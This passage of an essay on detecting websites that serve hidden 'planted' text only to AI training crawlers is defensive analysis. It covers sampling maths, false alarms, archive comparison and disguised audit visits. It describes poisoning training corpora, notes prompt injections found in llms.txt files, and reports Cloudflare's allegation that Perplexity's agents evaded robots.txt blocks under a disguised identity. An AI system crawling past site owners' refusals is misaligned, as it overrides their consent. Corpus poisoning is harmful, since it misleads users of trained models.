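The browser visits must come from addresses that nobody associates with the crawler. Invernizzi and colleagues also advised using addresses whose reverse DNS names don't reveal the operator.

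A real browser is safer than a simple program that uses a browser's name. In Chen and colleagues' tests, 10.4% of the sites that served a full copy of Chrome refused a simpler program calling itself Chrome. But a full browser also runs the page's scripts, which CCBot doesn't run, so the builder should save the page both as the browser first received it and after the scripts have run, and flag only crawled text that is missing from both versions.

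### How many pages to compare

Suppose that 5% of a site's pages contain crawler-only text. Each randomly chosen page then has a 95% chance of being clean, and the chance that 60 comparisons include at least one cloaked page is

$$1-0.95^{60}\approx 0.95$$

PARALLAX fetched at most three pages per site. If about 5% of a site's pages were cloaked, a random sample of three would include a cloaked page only 14% of the time. On a site like TIME, where about a quarter of the tested pages carried crawler-only ads, comparing 11 pages would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% of the pages were cloaked, the same chance would require about 300 comparisons. Random sampling therefore works well for finding a site that inserts text throughout its pages, but it is unlikely to find one altered article in a large newspaper's archive.

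Sixty comparisons per site would cover everything Common Crawl's February 2026 crawl collected from most sites. Common Crawl reported that the crawl held 2.1 billion pages from 37.1 million registered domains, or about 57 pages per domain, and large sites pull that average up.

The sample should come from the crawler's list of the pages it collected, since a page it never collected can't enter the corpus. A corpus builder therefore doesn't need to know what share of a whole site the crawler holds. Common Crawl has explained that this share is hard to work out, partly because only some sites publish an accurate list of their pages.

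### Why most of the first alarms would be false

Nobody knows how many sites cloak against training crawlers. Suppose 0.1% do, or 1,000 sites in a million. If the check catches 97% of them and wrongly flags 0.9% of the other 999,000, as PARALLAX did in its tests, it flags 970 sites that cloak and about 9,000 that don't, so about 90% of its flags are wrong.

Repeating the fetch removes most of the false alarms. Chen and colleagues found that 90% of alterations recurred, as did five in 41 chance flags. At those rates, about 870 true cases and 1,100 false ones would remain. The table compares this with a stricter initial threshold, which in their tests cut the false-alarm rate to 0.4% and the detection rate to 70%.

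| Check | Cloaking sites found | Honest sites flagged | Flagged sites that cloak |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison | 970 | 8,991 | 10% |
| One comparison with a stricter threshold | 701 | 3,996 | 15% |
| Comparison repeated after a few days | 873 | 1,096 | 44% |

Repeating the check does better on both counts, but the figures are rough because the recurrence rates are for pages and the 0.9% is for sites. The rate of 5 out of 41 also comes from a small sample, and the true rate could plausibly leave from about 500 to 2,300 honest sites. A server that shows planted text only once to each address would pass the repeated check unless the crawler returned from a different address.

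Comparing 60 pages per site also creates more chances for false flags. PARALLAX's 41 chance flags came from a sweep of 19,678 pages, or about one page in 480. At that rate, roughly one in eight sites that don't cloak would have at least one false flag among 60 pages. A builder could require two flagged pages before suspecting a site. That would cut the false-alarm rate to about 1%, but the chance of sampling enough cloaked pages from a site that cloaks 5% of its pages would fall from 95% to 81%. These figures assume that pages are independent, but a rotating box that appears on every page of a site could easily produce several false flags at once.

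Some sites always send crawlers a plainer page, and repeating the fetch won't remove these innocent differences as it does those from churn. In Chen and colleagues' measurements, sites altered pages for visits under training crawlers' names about 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points more often than for the extra Chrome visit. If other sites behave similarly, a million sites would include some 15,000 to 35,000 with a real but mostly harmless difference, far more than the 1,000 assumed to be planting text.

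Reviewers can shorten that list by reading only the text that the crawler alone received, and by grouping sites that share a hosting company. According to the IETF slides on refusals, a single rule at the hosting group Newfold Digital turned CCBot away from more than half a million sites. If thousands of unrelated sites on one host show the same difference, the host's software is probably the cause, although someone may have compromised the host.

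The harm from a mistake depends on what the builder removes. Dropping all the sites left after the repeated comparison would remove about one honest site in 900, a small loss for a web-sized corpus. Dropping every site that sends crawlers a plainer page would remove several percent of the web, including many popular sites. On pages that the builder has compared, it could instead delete just the sentences that only the crawler received.

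Deleting those sentences doesn't remove planted text from pages outside the sample. If three of 60 pages contain planted text, about 5% of the site's other pages probably do too. The builder should compare every page on the site or drop the site. If the site looks hacked, the builder should also tell the owner, who may be seeing only clean pages.

### Why the crawler's copy has to be genuine

An outsider who imitates a crawler can't be sure of receiving the same pages as the real one. Liu and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular sites of October 2024 as Chrome and then under two Anthropic crawler names. They chose those names because Anthropic did not publish its crawlers' IP addresses at the time, so sites were more likely to judge the visits by name. About 15% of the sites refused the Chrome visit, and another 14% blocked the Anthropic names. They acknowledged that they could not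 measure blocking based solely on a crawler's IP address. Now that Anthropic publishes its addresses, that limitation applies to ClaudeBot as well.

Reported refusal rates differ widely between the real CCBot and an imitation. According to the IETF slides, 1.68% of sites explicitly refused the real CCBot in late 2023, while 25.3% of popular sites refused Chen and colleagues' imitation in October 2026. Much of that gap may come from the three years between the studies and from the choice of sites, and the 2023 study left out sites that disallowed CCBot in robots.txt. The earlier comparison between Anthropic's real fetcher and an imitation is better evidence, because both requested the same pages.

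An outsider who imitates a crawler can't check sites that block the imitation, and may wrongly clear a site that shows planted text only to the crawler's real IP addresses. For GPTBot and ClaudeBot, only the company that runs the crawler has a copy of what the site served to it.

Site owners face the same problem when they check their own pages. *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* (Burns, 2026) presents a Common Crawl guide with five checks of whether AI systems can reach a site. According to Search Engine Journal, the owner does all five by hand, and one involves fetching the homepage under CCBot's name. On a hacked site, this could reveal text that the intruder sends to anyone using that name, but it would miss text sent only to CCBot's real IP addresses. The owner could find that text by comparing Common Crawl's archived copy of the page with their own file.

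### Comparing archives

An easier check a builder could make is to compare Common Crawl's copy of a page with an existing copy from another collection, such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which keeps dated copies. An AI company could also compare its own crawler's copy with Common Crawl's. Neither comparison requires a disguised visit or puts any load on the site.

The main difficulty is that archives capture pages on different dates. Common Crawl collected its July 2026 archive between 7 and 25 July, and another archive may have captured the same page months earlier or later. A paragraph that appears only in the later copy could be an honest correction rather than cloaking. Measuring how much a page changes over a minute or two doesn't show how much it changes in a month.

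Corpus builders can compare another archive's copy of a page with CCBot's copies from before and after it. Suppose CCBot's copies from June and August both contain a sentence that the other archive's July copy lacks. An honest site would have had to remove the sentence and then put it back, which is uncommon for ordinary text, though a seasonal notice or a rotating advert could come and go this way. This pattern is a good reason to fetch the page again. The method needs three usable copies in the right order, so it will miss many pages, especially on obscure sites that crawlers seldom visit.

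Missing text is weaker evidence of cloaking than added text in these comparisons, because a long page may lack its ending in one archive and have it in another. Common Crawl has cut off files at 5 MiB since March 2025, and did so at 1 MiB before then, according to a notice with Burns's post.

Two archives can also match because both hold the planted text. The other archive's crawler may identify itself as openly as CCBot does, and a server could send planted text to every crawler it recognizes. Comparing archives therefore helps find sites that may be cloaking, particularly those that target just one crawler, but it can't show that a site is clean.

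Outsiders can now do some of this checking. In 2026, Common Crawl announced that web pages can read its archive directly, and suggested that developers use this access to build tools for comparing copies. A journalist who suspects a site of cloaking could check dozens of its pages without running a crawler.

### The dispute over undeclared visits

A comparison crawl works only if the browser visits don't appear to come from the AI company. Search engines made similar visits to protect the people who clicked on their results, and most site owners wanted to appear in those results. AI companies can expect less tolerance, because many owners get few or no readers in return for their pages and expect AI crawlers to identify themselves so that owners can decide whether to allow them.

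*Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (Corral, Singhal and colleagues, August 2025) presents Cloudflare's case against Perplexity, the AI search company. Some Cloudflare customers had complained that Perplexity could still read their pages after they had disallowed its crawlers in robots.txt and blocked both of the crawlers' declared names. Cloudflare registered several new domains that no search engine had indexed and disallowed all crawlers in their robots.txt files. When its staff asked Perplexity about the sites, Perplexity gave detailed answers about their content.

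According to Corral and colleagues, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, another visitor came that identified itself as Chrome on a Mac. It used IP addresses not on Perplexity's published list and switched between networks. They put this disguised traffic at 3–6 million requests a day across tens of thousands of domains, compared with 20–25 million for the declared crawler. In the same test, ChatGPT's fetcher stopped after reading robots.txt and did not return under another name. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the disguised visitor.

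Perplexity rejected the accusation. TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* reports that the company called the analysis technically flawed and said Cloudflare had attributed unrelated traffic to it, in an apparent mix-up involving a third-party service that Perplexity used. Perplexity also argued that its visits were not crawling in the usual sense because its agents "only fetch content when a real person requests something specific", in a passage quoted by Contrary Research. It added that a company unable to tell a helpful assistant from a malicious scraper should not decide which traffic is legitimate. Search Engine Land's *AI search fight* reports that Perplexity suggested Cloudflare was either seeking publicity or technically incompetent.

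The objection about unrelated traffic could well undermine the daily totals, which only Cloudflare could count. It is a weaker answer to the test with new domains, because Perplexity's answers contained details from the hidden pages. A third-party service might have made those visits, but Perplexity still used the results. The argument about users explains why a page was fetched, but not why the visitor called itself Chrome after a block. Cloudflare also had an interest in the outcome, since it sells the controls it accused Perplexity of evading.

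An audit would differ from this mainly in what the site had agreed to. The operator would revisit only pages that the site had just given to its declared crawler, and would skip any site that disallowed or refused that crawler. It would delete the browser copy after the comparison, using it for nothing else, so the disguise would not give it any text that the site had withheld. The audit would still break one of the rules that Corral and colleagues set out for well-meaning crawlers, which is to identify themselves honestly and avoid stealth.

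Request volume may not distinguish an audit for cloaking from disguised crawling. Two browser visits to each of 60 pages make 120 disguised requests per site, a small load for any one owner. Across a million sites, an AI company could hardly call the audit a spot check. It would send 120 million requests, or four million a day over a month, which is within the range that Cloudflare reported for Perplexity's disguised traffic.

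A much smaller audit would show whether the problem is worth pursuing. If a builder checked 3,000 randomly chosen sites and confirmed no cases, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of sites cloak in a way the check would catch. Checking them would take 360,000 disguised requests, close to the 354,204 in Chen and colleagues' main sweep, which took about two hours on one 16-core machine. Full browsers would be slower, but a company that trains large models could still easily afford them.

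An operator could make disguised audits easier to accept by announcing them. It could publish their purpose, a limit on visits per site and a contact address, and release the IP addresses it used once the audits were over. Site owners could then find the visits in their logs and correct their statistics. The operator should also keep the browser from loading adverts, since Microsoft's disguised checks distorted advertising reports. A small audit on these terms seems justified because it protects people who will rely on the model and takes almost nothing from the sites, but there is no comparable justification for collecting training text in disguise.

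Bot protection could hinder even a well-run audit. Cloudflare classed all the disguised traffic it attributed to Perplexity as automated, and none of it passed the tests Cloudflare sets for suspicious visitors. An audit browser might fail these tests too, which would leave many protected sites out of the comparison. If Cloudflare detected the audit, it might also revoke the verified status of the company's declared crawler, as it did with Perplexity's.

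Cloudflare and similar intermediaries deliver pages to both crawlers and people, so they could compare the two versions without any disguise. However, they would be checking their own paying customers. In the case that Chen and colleagues matched to TIME, an intermediary had produced the page with the bank's advertising.

### What crawler operators have said

The titles and summaries of posts on Common Crawl's blog from August 2025 to November 2026 don't mention a check for cloaking, though Common Crawl could be running checks without announcing them. The closest post analyses 584,107 llms.txt files from the July 2026 crawl, a few of which contained prompt injections, which are instructions meant to take control of a model that reads them. The analysis covered one kind of file as CCBot received it, and the summary doesn't mention comparing the files with browser copies. Common Crawl's advice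 about false CCBots addresses the reverse problem of how sites can recognise its crawler.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google compares the pages its training crawler collects with the pages people see, or whether any AI company has published a rule against cloaking aimed at training. Perplexity's warning to publishers over TIME's ads and Google's policy on manipulating AI answers come close, but both concern search.

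A company has a good reason to keep the details of a check private, because seeders could use them to avoid it, but a rule can only deter people who know about it. The rule would have to allow Markdown copies, pre-rendered pages and other changes of format, while forbidding claims that a site shows to the crawler and hides from people. If the rule were public, publishers such as TIME would know in advance whether a labelled advertisement for crawlers could get them excluded from the corpus.
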